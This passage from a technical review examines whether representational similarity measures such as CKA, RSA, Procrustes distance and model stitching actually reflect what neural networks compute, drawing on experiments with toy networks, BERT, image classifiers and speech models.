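- **Emotions.** Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although joy and sadness are opposites.
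- **Nonsense categories.** Five groups of about 100 random words each ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") gave the same perpendicular directions and the same polytopes as animals did.
- **Random unembeddings.** The geometry also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding matrix.

Their explanation is that whitening produces nearly perpendicular vectors in any space with many dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then have the predicted geometry. Real models usually have more tokens than dimensions. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016.

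The argument doesn't depend on the unembeddings being random. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so if the $n$ whitened token vectors have equal lengths in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between one token and all the others must be

$$\frac{n/d-1}{n-1}.$$

For Llama 2 7B, this means a typical cosine of about 0.015 in absolute value, whatever the model has learned.

Polytopes are even easier to get. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and a few random points in thousands of dimensions almost never lie in a space with fewer dimensions than their number requires.

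The nonsense categories and random unembeddings are strong evidence that neither perpendicular directions nor polytopes are enough by themselves to show learned structure. The emotion test is weaker because words for joy and sadness can often fill the same place in a sentence, so it isn't obvious that their cosine should be negative. A commenter on LessWrong also questioned what the plots in both works could show. The mammals are already included when calculating the "animal" direction, and the vertical axis appears to be the "mammal" direction minus its component along "animal". The axes are then perpendicular by construction, and the mammals' position follows largely from their use in defining the axes.

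Some of Park and colleagues' other evidence still holds. For almost all of the 27 concepts, word pairs expressing the concept aligned with its direction far more than random word pairs did, even though the researchers left each pair out of the average they compared it with. High dimensionality can't explain this alignment, because it makes unrelated directions nearly perpendicular. The high scores between related concepts are harder to interpret. If the directions for two verb concepts are computed by subtracting the same base forms, their cosine is about 0.5 even when all the unembeddings are random.

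Park and colleagues did not reply in the LessWrong discussion. Yao and colleagues comment that stating the inner product explicitly at least turns the dispute into a precise question about which inner product makes concepts perpendicular. Later papers, including *When Language Representations Interact* and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still build on the causal inner product. Comparing each real concept with random groups of words of the same size would show how much of its geometry goes beyond what whitening guarantees.

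### What human ratings and task labels can validate

Most tests of corrected measures use human judgment as the standard. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), for example, applies Mu and Viswanath's method to contextual models and compares the resulting cosines with people's similarity ratings. Good agreement shows that the activations contain information about meaning and that the measure can extract it. Such evidence is enough for search or paraphrase detection, where the goal is to match what people consider similar.

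But a correction can improve agreement with human ratings by removing information the network uses. If the leading components encode word frequency, removing them should bring the scores closer to ratings of meaning, but frequency is very useful for predicting the next token. In Qwen-14B, accuracy fell sharply when Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions, which favour frequent tokens. If researchers chose how many components to remove based on agreement with human ratings, they would therefore fit the measure to people's judgments rather than to the network's predictions.

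Rank agreement with labels also shows only how well a measure orders pairs. Some of Parupudi's measures gave raw scores much closer to the labels than others did, but fitting an order-preserving rescaling to each measure reduced the spread in their errors from 0.052 to 0.0025. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore mean different degrees of similarity in different models, even where cosine ranks pairs well.

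Task labels may not measure similarity. In the two inference datasets, Parupudi counted a pair of sentences as similar only if the first implied the second. But two sentences that contradict each other can have the same subject and almost the same words. A high cosine for such a pair counts as an error in this test, although it may accurately reflect what the activations share.

Oikarinen and colleagues use labels that are closer to the network's own computation, because many of their units are in the final layer of a classifier, where the correct concept for a unit is the class it represents. They caution that hidden units may differ systematically from final-layer units. Their tests also cover only which inputs activate a unit, though they consider it equally important to explain how the unit's activation changes the output. Testing a correction against the network itself would also require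 measuring effects on the output, for example by replacing the components that the correction removes with their average and measuring how much the predictions change.

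## Networks trained on known features: when similarity misses part of the computation

Nobody has a full list of what a large trained model computes, so an analyst can't check whether a similarity score has left something out. Researchers can get around this by training a small network to compute features they have chosen. If the network gets all of them right on new inputs, its activations must encode them in some form, and the researchers know this before they measure any similarity.

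In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used this design to test whether features that matter equally to a network's output also take up equal shares of its activations. Each network had several outputs, each determined by a different feature of the input, and the features were statistically independent. In nearly all the experiments, the outputs were correct for every feature on more than 95% of new inputs, and often on all of them.

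### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

The simplest experiments used a network with four hidden layers and inputs made up of 32 zeros and ones (64 according to the paper's appendix). The easy feature was the value of a single input, $A$. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2.$$

The remaining inputs were noise, which the network had to learn to ignore. Changing any one of the four inputs changes the hard feature, so knowing only three of them gives no information about it.

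Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. For a yes-or-no feature that is present in a share $p$ of the inputs, this works out as

$$R_f^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta_f\rVert^2}{\text{total variance}},$$

where $\delta_f$ is the difference between the average activation with the feature and the average without it.

By the end of training, the network classified both features perfectly, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Each feature was present in half of the inputs, so this roughly tenfold difference in variance means that changing the easy feature moved the average activation about three times as far as changing the hard one ($\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$).

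The hard feature's small share of the variance was enough to control the network's answer about it. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the answer about feature $f$ for every test input by adding or subtracting a multiple of $\delta_f$, and the answers about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one. Variance measures how far the activations move when a feature changes, not how much the output depends on that feature.

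Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost at once, and a linear classifier could already recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. Training the network on the hard feature first made the gap smaller, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

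The rest arises because networks can compute a hard feature in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could compute it with a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "not both", while another could use a unit for "only $X$" and a unit for "only $Y$".

| $X$, $Y$ | XOR | "At least one", "not both" | "Only $X$", "only $Y$" |
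|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

XOR equals the sum of the two units minus 1 in the first network, and the sum of the two units in the second. The first network has identical activations for 01 and 10 and puts 00 and 11 farthest apart, while the second has identical activations for 00 and 11 and puts 01 and 10 farthest apart. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation therefore gives a score of −1, the lowest possible, although both networks compute the same function. XOR explains only a third of the variance in each network's activations, and the rest comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value.

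To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by all combinations of the inputs that determine the hard feature (16 combinations when there are four inputs). This captures every way of computing the feature from those inputs alone. When the network learned both features together, the gap remained large. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed.

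### Prevalence, position and architecture

How common a feature is also affects how much of the variance in a network's activations it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the inputs, and the other in a tenth. The networks classified all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones.

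The researchers suggest that common features receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. But some of the difference follows from the formula alone. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a common feature and 0.09 for a rare one, so a rare feature that moved the activations just as far would explain only 36% as much variance. Testing on inputs where every feature is present half the time would remove this part of the effect.

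In transformers, a feature's position in the output sequence also mattered. The researchers trained transformers on 128 datasets in which the input was a string of letters and the output was a sequence of answers about different parts of it. Just before the output, features whose answers came earlier in the sequence generally explained more variance. At the end of the encoder, the half of the transformer that processes the input, the order had little effect.

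Another experiment used simple English sentences generated from a grammar. Near the output, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained far more variance than features with only two values, such as whether that noun was singular or plural.

These effects don't provide a rule for correcting similarity scores. On images of coloured, textured shapes, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have residual connections, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour first. When the images contained two extra objects and every label had only two values, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the simple networks, the choice of optimiser made little difference unless training included dropout, which randomly switches off units. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser,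 the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one.

### What principal components and RSA pick up

Principal component analysis orders directions by variance, so its first components mostly describe the easy feature. In the two-feature network, the first two components showed two clusters that matched the value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

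With more easy features, the hard feature appeared in lower-ranked components. In plots of the components, it first appeared in the third when there was one easy feature and in the sixth when there were four. Removing the top components damaged the easy feature first. Deleting them to improve a similarity score would therefore remove information that this network needs for one of its two outputs.

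As a simplified example of the effect on RSA, suppose a layer encodes only these two features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. In suitable units, the squared distance between two inputs is 10 if they differ only in the easy feature, 1 if they differ only in the hard one, and 11 if they differ in both. The table uses RSA on squared distances to compare this layer with two others that each encode only one feature.

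| Compared with a layer that encodes | Features in common | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the easy feature | 1 of 2 | 0.995 |
| Only the hard feature | 1 of 2 | 0.10 |

Linear CKA gives the same two scores, because it weights each component by its eigenvalue squared.

In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues show that networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

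A larger comparison in the 2024 paper used networks trained on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only simple linear features. A likely reason is that a network has to represent the individual inputs before it can combine them. Linear features require only this first step, so all the networks would share it, but the odd-or-even networks would then combine the inputs in different ways, as in the XOR example.

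Switching to another common measure did not help. Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns with Euclidean and cosine distances, and with Pearson and Spearman correlation.

### Whether representations can give a complete account

In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues ask whether researchers could ever fully understand a system by analysing its representations. They doubt that a new similarity measure would be enough. A measure that ignored variance and weighted all directions equally would include many that don't affect the output, because most directions don't. The two-feature network has 64 units in its last hidden layer and two outputs, each a weighted sum of those units, so at most two directions can influence its answers. A measure that weighted all 64 directions equally would mostly compare noise.

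Interventions such as adding $\delta_f$ give stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on using principal components, regression or clustering. If those methods miss a feature, nobody tests it. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another feature's contribution, which makes the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for what causes each part of it.

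Homomorphic encryption shows how little a system's representations can reveal about its computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. To add two numbers, for instance, the computer combines their encrypted versions and gets a result that decrypts to the sum. Each step of an ordinary calculation has an encrypted counterpart, so the system computes reliably even though its intermediate values were designed to be unreadable.

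Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute with a feature without representing it in a form that a distance measure or a linear classifier would detect, but it is not evidence that trained networks do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that constraints like this may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

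*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on methods for RSA, gives the general argument for studying distances. Once the measurement noise is equal in all directions, the full matrix of distances captures the information available to any linear readout. The simplified example supports this, since its distances of 1, 10 and 11 reveal both features. The hard feature almost disappears only when RSA reduces the comparison of two matrices to one correlation.

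Analysts can avoid this loss by comparing the matrix with a separate prediction for each feature, but they have to know which features to predict. Artificial networks also usually produce exactly the same activation for the same input, so analysts have no measured noise to help them judge how large a distance has to be before it matters.

Lampinen and colleagues also defend analysing representations, because the features that dominate the variance do affect behaviour. The network trained on both features resembles the easy-only network because the two share a computation. Variance can also influence later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that depended equally on both features, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one if both predicted the label well. A high similarity score is therefore good evidence that two networks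 share some of their computation, but not that they share all of it.

### Test inputs that hide a difference

In all these networks, the hard feature was present in the activations, and the network's own output weights could recover it. A similarity score can also mislead when the test inputs don't reveal a difference between two networks. Applying another measure to the same activations may not help then, and the remedy is to test other inputs.

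*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with RSA. In the mimic effect, systems that use different features get a high RSA score because those features vary together in the test inputs. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

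The first demonstration used points in a plane and two systems defined by formulas. The similarity of two inputs depended on the Euclidean distance between them in one system and on their cosine in the other.

| Centres of the two groups of inputs | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres | Correlation between the systems' similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
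| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1.00 | Low |

Both rows use the same two systems. In the first dataset, points from different groups are both far apart and in different directions, so the two systems agree. In the second, the groups' centres lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the distance-based system separates the groups clearly.

Dujmović and colleagues then trained one CIFAR-10 image classifier on ordinary photographs and others on copies in which a single coloured pixel marked the class, with a different position for each of the ten classes. The networks trained on the marked images classified them perfectly but were near chance without the pixel, which had no effect on the network trained on ordinary photographs.

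In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On marked images, the RSA score between the two networks was then about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match those distances, and it was low in every version when the test images had no pixel.

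Both networks sorted the marked images into the same classes, so RSA detected a real agreement. But they used different features to do so, as removing the pixel shows.

The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues used 3,200 images for which other researchers had recorded activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They marked each image with a small patch and arranged the patches to match the distances between categories in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

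These two experiments show only that the mimic effect is possible, because the researchers chose the positions to produce it. Their last experiment is more realistic. They marked images from six categories with pixels, placing the pixels for related categories closer together without using any measured distances. For example, pixels for faces were near those for other faces, and pixels for animate things were far from those for inanimate ones. Networks trained on these pixels matched recordings from the human brain as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on randomly placed pixels matched them less well.

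Related categories tend to share many properties, including shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses one property could easily resemble a brain that uses another. Dujmović and colleagues call such errors "not just possible but also probable", but say their experiments can't show whether existing datasets contain these confounds. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a later workshop paper, argues that existing datasets probably do contain them, and calls for experiments that alter images to remove them.

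Larger samples would not solve this problem. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats the tested stimuli as a random sample so that conclusions also apply to other stimuli of the same kind. But if shape and texture are correlated throughout that kind of image, they will also be correlated in every new sample. Separating them requires images in which shapes appear without their usual textures.

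Some philosophers hold that a representation consists entirely of its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same distances between their representations have the same representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the distances still depend on the chosen stimuli, and that many researchers want to know which properties of an image a system uses. They say their results don't count against RSA itself, which works well for testing specific hypotheses.

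*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that test inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. In its example, four ReLU units encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each unit responds to directions within 90 degrees of its own. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly even if all four preferred directions are rotated together by any angle.

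Suppose the test directions are also 90 degrees apart. If they match the units' preferred directions, the activations for neighbouring test directions have a cosine similarity of 0. If all four units are turned by 45 degrees, the similarity is 0.5. Turning the test directions instead of the units has the same effect. Testing only opposite directions would hide the difference, because the similarity of their activations is always 0. The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike.

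### From small networks to language models

The networks with known features are tiny compared with current language models. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers with four layers in each half and 128 dimensions, which learned a few independent features with separate outputs. A language model combines many overlapping features into one set of probabilities for the next token, so experimenters can't ensure that two of its features have equal roles.

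One small network is enough to prove that a feature can be essential even if it has very little variance. Conversely, Macocco and colleagues found that a large model, OPT-13B, depends very little on its most extreme dimensions.

Small networks are much less reliable for predicting which features will dominate. In ResNets, architecture and labels can reverse the order of dominance, and the dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel studied varied mainly with position and punctuation. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the earlier stages of their experiments, when easy features dominated, because developers rarely train such models to full convergence. They also cite a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, which found that networks tend to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, though complex features still contribute. We can't infer from either point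 which features are easy for a language model.

Their most complete correction, which counts every input pattern relevant to a feature, isn't practical for language models either. It needed 16 patterns for the odd-or-even feature, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts. To use the correction, researchers would first have to know which few properties of the text the feature depends on.

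## Benchmarks: do similarity scores track differences in behaviour?

The features of ordinary networks are unknown, so researchers can use behaviour to judge similarity measures instead. They can collect many networks whose behaviour differs by known amounts and check whether similarity scores fall as those differences grow. Ding and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021 to apply their criterion that a measure should respond only to changes that affect function.

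### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding and colleagues began by assuming that networks that differ only in their random starting weights should look similar, and that a layer that has lost important principal components should look different from the original. They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of a layer's activations.

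PWCCA failed the test with random starting weights. In pairs of BERT models that differed only in those weights, layer 7 of one model was further by PWCCA from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance gave this kind of result only when the layers compared within a network were four or five apart.

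In the other test, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They measured the damage with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations to label film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between networks with different starting weights.

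| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing deleted) | 0% | 80% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the change, only about 23 of BERT's 768 dimensions were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. This is expected, because CKA weights components by their squared eigenvalues. The small components contain information about sentiment, although a probe can't show that BERT uses it.

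### Rank correlation with behaviour

To make the test quantitative, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They calculated how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two quantities. A correlation of 1 means that distance and accuracy difference rank the representations in the same order.

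| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
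| Image classifier's training run | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA and PWCCA each do best in some rows and worse in others, while Procrustes distance is usually close to the best. The 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained weights and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed only from activations on ordinary sentences still partly predicted which models would fail on the misleading pairs. Some differences between training runs that had looked like noise therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

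None of the measures did well in the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for new measures. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these collections, or that it is hard to account for differences from pretraining and fine-tuning together. The benchmark contains 30,480 examples, but 26,600 of them come from the test on corrupted photographs, where the correlations are close to zero. The evidence that measures can track behaviour therefore comes from a much smaller set of BERT models and image classifiers.

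### ReSi: grounding by prediction and by design

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of the six tests are grounded by prediction, meaning that similarity scores should correlate with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four are grounded by design. The researchers train networks in ways that ought to make some of them more alike than others, and check whether the scores agree:

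- **Random labels.** Networks trained with the same share of randomised labels should be more alike than networks trained with different shares.
- **Shortcuts.** The same should hold for networks trained on data where an added feature gives away the label equally often.
- **Augmentation.** It should also hold for networks trained with the same amount of altered data.
- **Layer order.** Nearby layers of one network should be more alike than distant ones.

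No measure was best in every domain. Averaged over all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first for vision. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA did not stand out. Results also depended on the network, even within the same test. In the shortcut test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for an image classifier and a graph network (a score of 1.00) but scored 0.38 for BERT.

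Preprocessing also mattered. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they rescale each representation to the same overall size. For one graph network, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it. For BERT models trained on random labels, the version without rescaling scored higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.49.

The two tests grounded by prediction can also give conflicting results for the same networks. The table shows results for ten BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

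| Measure | Correlation with accuracy difference | Correlation with output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 |

CKA scores here track differences in the models' outputs fairly well, but they do not track differences in accuracy. Accuracy is the cruder measure of behaviour, because two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them. Comparing outputs reveals such disagreements, but output differences may come from the final classification layer rather than from the activations being compared. The correlations are also uncertain, since all 45 pairs come from the same ten models.

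The tests grounded by design avoid this choice but depend on the training having the intended effect. Klabunde and colleagues checked each network's performance for signs that it did, but they acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside. In their shortcut test, the test inputs contain random shortcuts that no longer match the labels. This avoids the confounding that let networks trained on marked images resemble brain recordings.

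Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. Distance correlation works like CKA but uses centred distance matrices instead of kernel matrices. This advice applies to the last hidden layer of fine-tuned classifiers, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. It can't be relied on for the middle layers of larger language models, where massive activations can dominate CKA.

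### Where newer measures lead

Most measures compare one layer with another, although behaviour depends on the whole network. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) combine several layers before comparing networks. They convert each layer's matrix of similarities between inputs into the transition probabilities of a random walk that is more likely to step between similar inputs. Multiplying the transition matrices of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. Pairs of inputs that are similar in only one layer then count for less than pairs that are similar in several. They compare the combined matrices of two networks using the CKA or distance correlation formula. They also test a version that takes several steps within a single layer.

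The table compares the best of their four measures with the best earlier one in each test.

| Test | Best earlier measure | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|
| ReSi, SmolLM2, output difference | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ReSi, SmolLM2, accuracy difference | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ReSi, BERT, output difference | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ReSi, BERT, accuracy difference | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| ReSi, ResNet-18, accuracy difference | 0.36 | 0.38 |
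| ReSi, VGG-11, accuracy difference | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Ding's challenge set, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Ding's challenge set, numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The paper labels the challenge-set figures as Kendall correlations, but its values for older measures match Ding and colleagues' Spearman correlations, so the column headings are probably switched.

The gains on SmolLM2's outputs and on antonyms are large, though even the improved correlation for numerical reasoning is weak. Some of the advantage may come from using more data, since the earlier measures use only one layer. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for outputs. If the researchers chose the layers after seeing these results, the gains are somewhat exaggerated.

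*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the CKA between models to how they behave when they interact, and finds consistent trends with four versions of CKA and two ways of combining layers. The trends are therefore unlikely to depend on one setting, but they could still depend on the choice of CKA, because the four versions may share weaknesses that Procrustes distance or nearest-neighbour overlap would not have.

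### Model families as the standard

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well similarity measures separate families of models. It compares 35 image models from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. A good measure should give two models from the same family a higher score than two from different families. The paper reports the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations, a statistic known as d-prime.

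| Measure | What it allows when matching two models | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | No matching, compares distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairing units, with partial matches | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 3.03 |
| Linear regression | Any linear map | 2.02 |

Among the three measures that match units or dimensions, the stricter ones separated the families better. RSA, which did not stand out in ReSi, ranked first here. The comparison did not include CKA.

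Family membership is less closely tied to behaviour than the other standards are. All the models were trained on the same photographs, and two from different families may give nearly the same answers. A measure can still separate them by detecting traces of architecture that do not affect those answers, which would be a fault under Ding's criterion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard rests on human intuition and that models from different families sometimes develop similar representations. Their ranking is useful to someone who wants to identify a model's architecture or training method, but it does not show which measure best reflects a model's behaviour.

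### Model stitching

Unlike these measures, model stitching takes the later weights into account. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trainable layer (a linear map plus a constant) while all other weights stay fixed. If the combined network still works well, the later layers can use the other network's activations. Godfrey and colleagues used a form of stitching with two CIFAR-10 networks.

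*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) relates stitching to geometry by showing that kernel alignment can bound the error of a stitched network. But successful stitching doesn't mean that the two networks use the same features of the input. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, follow up Smith and colleagues' earlier demonstration of this problem. Like Dujmović and colleagues, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs in which the colour of an added pixel gave away the class, and it again did barely better than chance without the pixel. They then used a trainable layer to join its early layers to the later layers of an ordinary network. On photographs with the pixel, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the ordinary network's if the join was deep enough, because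 the trainable layer only had to translate one network's code for a class such as "cat" into the other's.

Athanasiadis and colleagues correct for this by changing the images used to train the stitching layer. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations nearly match those for the photograph. They then train the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's response to the resulting image. If both networks rely on the same features, that response should be close to the second network's response to the original photograph. If not, the two responses may be unrelated, and the stitching layer learns a mapping that fails on real photographs.

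With this correction, agreement for the network trained on marked images fell to chance. Agreement fell less for a network trained normally from different starting weights, and least when the researchers stitched a network to itself. The correction also mostly prevented the stitching layer from learning to use marks that were absent from both networks' training images. It also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors). Standard stitching had made the two kinds of network look alike.

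However, Athanasiadis and colleagues chose these tests because they expected certain networks to be dissimilar, and they say there is no definitive standard of functional similarity. The two networks give the same answers on marked photographs, so whether to call them similar depends on whether unmarked photographs matter too.

If similarity scores reflect function, they should help predict which networks can be stitched together. To test this, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a separate network to predict CKA and four other scores from the weights that produce two layers' activations, without running the models. They then used the predicted scores to choose five of 20 possible connections between image classifiers before training any stitching layers. The best stitched networks found this way lost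 less accuracy than those found by competing selection methods, although the predictor was not trained on stitching results.

This is good evidence that scores contain information about which layers are compatible. But predicting the scores more accurately did not always lead to better choices. A version that processed both layers together predicted scores more accurately than one that processed each layer separately, but it chose worse connections on CIFAR-10.

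### Similarity as usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) puts stitching and geometric measures into one framework. A representation's usable information about a task is the amount by which it lowers the prediction error of the best predictor from a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if neither has usable information about the input that the other lacks.

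To measure representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega predict one representation from the other with the best map $\psi$ from a family $\mathcal V$:

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2) = 1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\lVert Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}.$$

They compute this in both directions and keep the lower score. Allowing more maps can only raise the score, so the same two representations may score as dissimilar if $\mathcal V$ contains only rotations and as nearly identical if it contains every linear map.

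The tests of the framework covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 comparisons between layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, because a later layer may have discarded information that an earlier one still has. A single successful stitch therefore doesn't establish that two layers are equivalent. Similarity also depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, which groups 100 classes into 20 broader ones, layers were nearly always at least as similar for the broad classes as for the narrow ones.

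In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed the score that allows rotation and uniform scaling, with $r^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91. SVCCA, which discards small components, followed it less closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.65. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. As the representational score approached 1, a stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy, but many pairs with low scores could also be stitched successfully.

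The proof that representational similarity is sufficient applies only when each representation can be recovered from the other without loss, so a score that is merely high is weaker evidence. Suppose one layer encodes an easy feature and a hard one, and the hard one accounts for 5% of the variance, as in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. A second layer, identical except that it lacks the hard feature, would score 0.95, but no predictor could recover the hard feature from it. The experiments would rarely reveal this problem because they used ordinary image classification, where the large components tend to matter most. They also did not include transformers.

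This is compatible with the results of Braun and colleagues, whose networks could have identical hidden activations but different functions. They use "function" to mean what a network actually outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega ask what later layers could compute from the activations if a suitable map connected them.

### Vowels as an outside reference

All these standards depend on how networks behave or on how researchers expect them to differ. In October 2026, Khaous and Wisniewski instead compared speech models with measurements of vowels that phoneticians can make without those models. Each vowel has two main resonances, called formants, which depend on the height of the tongue and how far back it is. When vowels are plotted by their formants, similar-sounding ones are close together. The researchers used RSA to check how well the distances between vowels in a model's activations matched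 the distances in this plot.

They tested 27 representations in 15 languages, each with between five and 28 vowel categories. The typical RSA score was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple measurements of the sound spectrum, 0.50 for untrained networks, and 0.33 for an image model applied to pictures of the sound. Since untrained networks typically score 0.50, a score at that level would not be evidence that a model had learned anything about vowels.

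Formant measurements used directly as a representation scored only 0.76, although they include the two formants that define the reference. The lower score must therefore come from the two extra formants, or from how the analysis averages, scales and compares the values.

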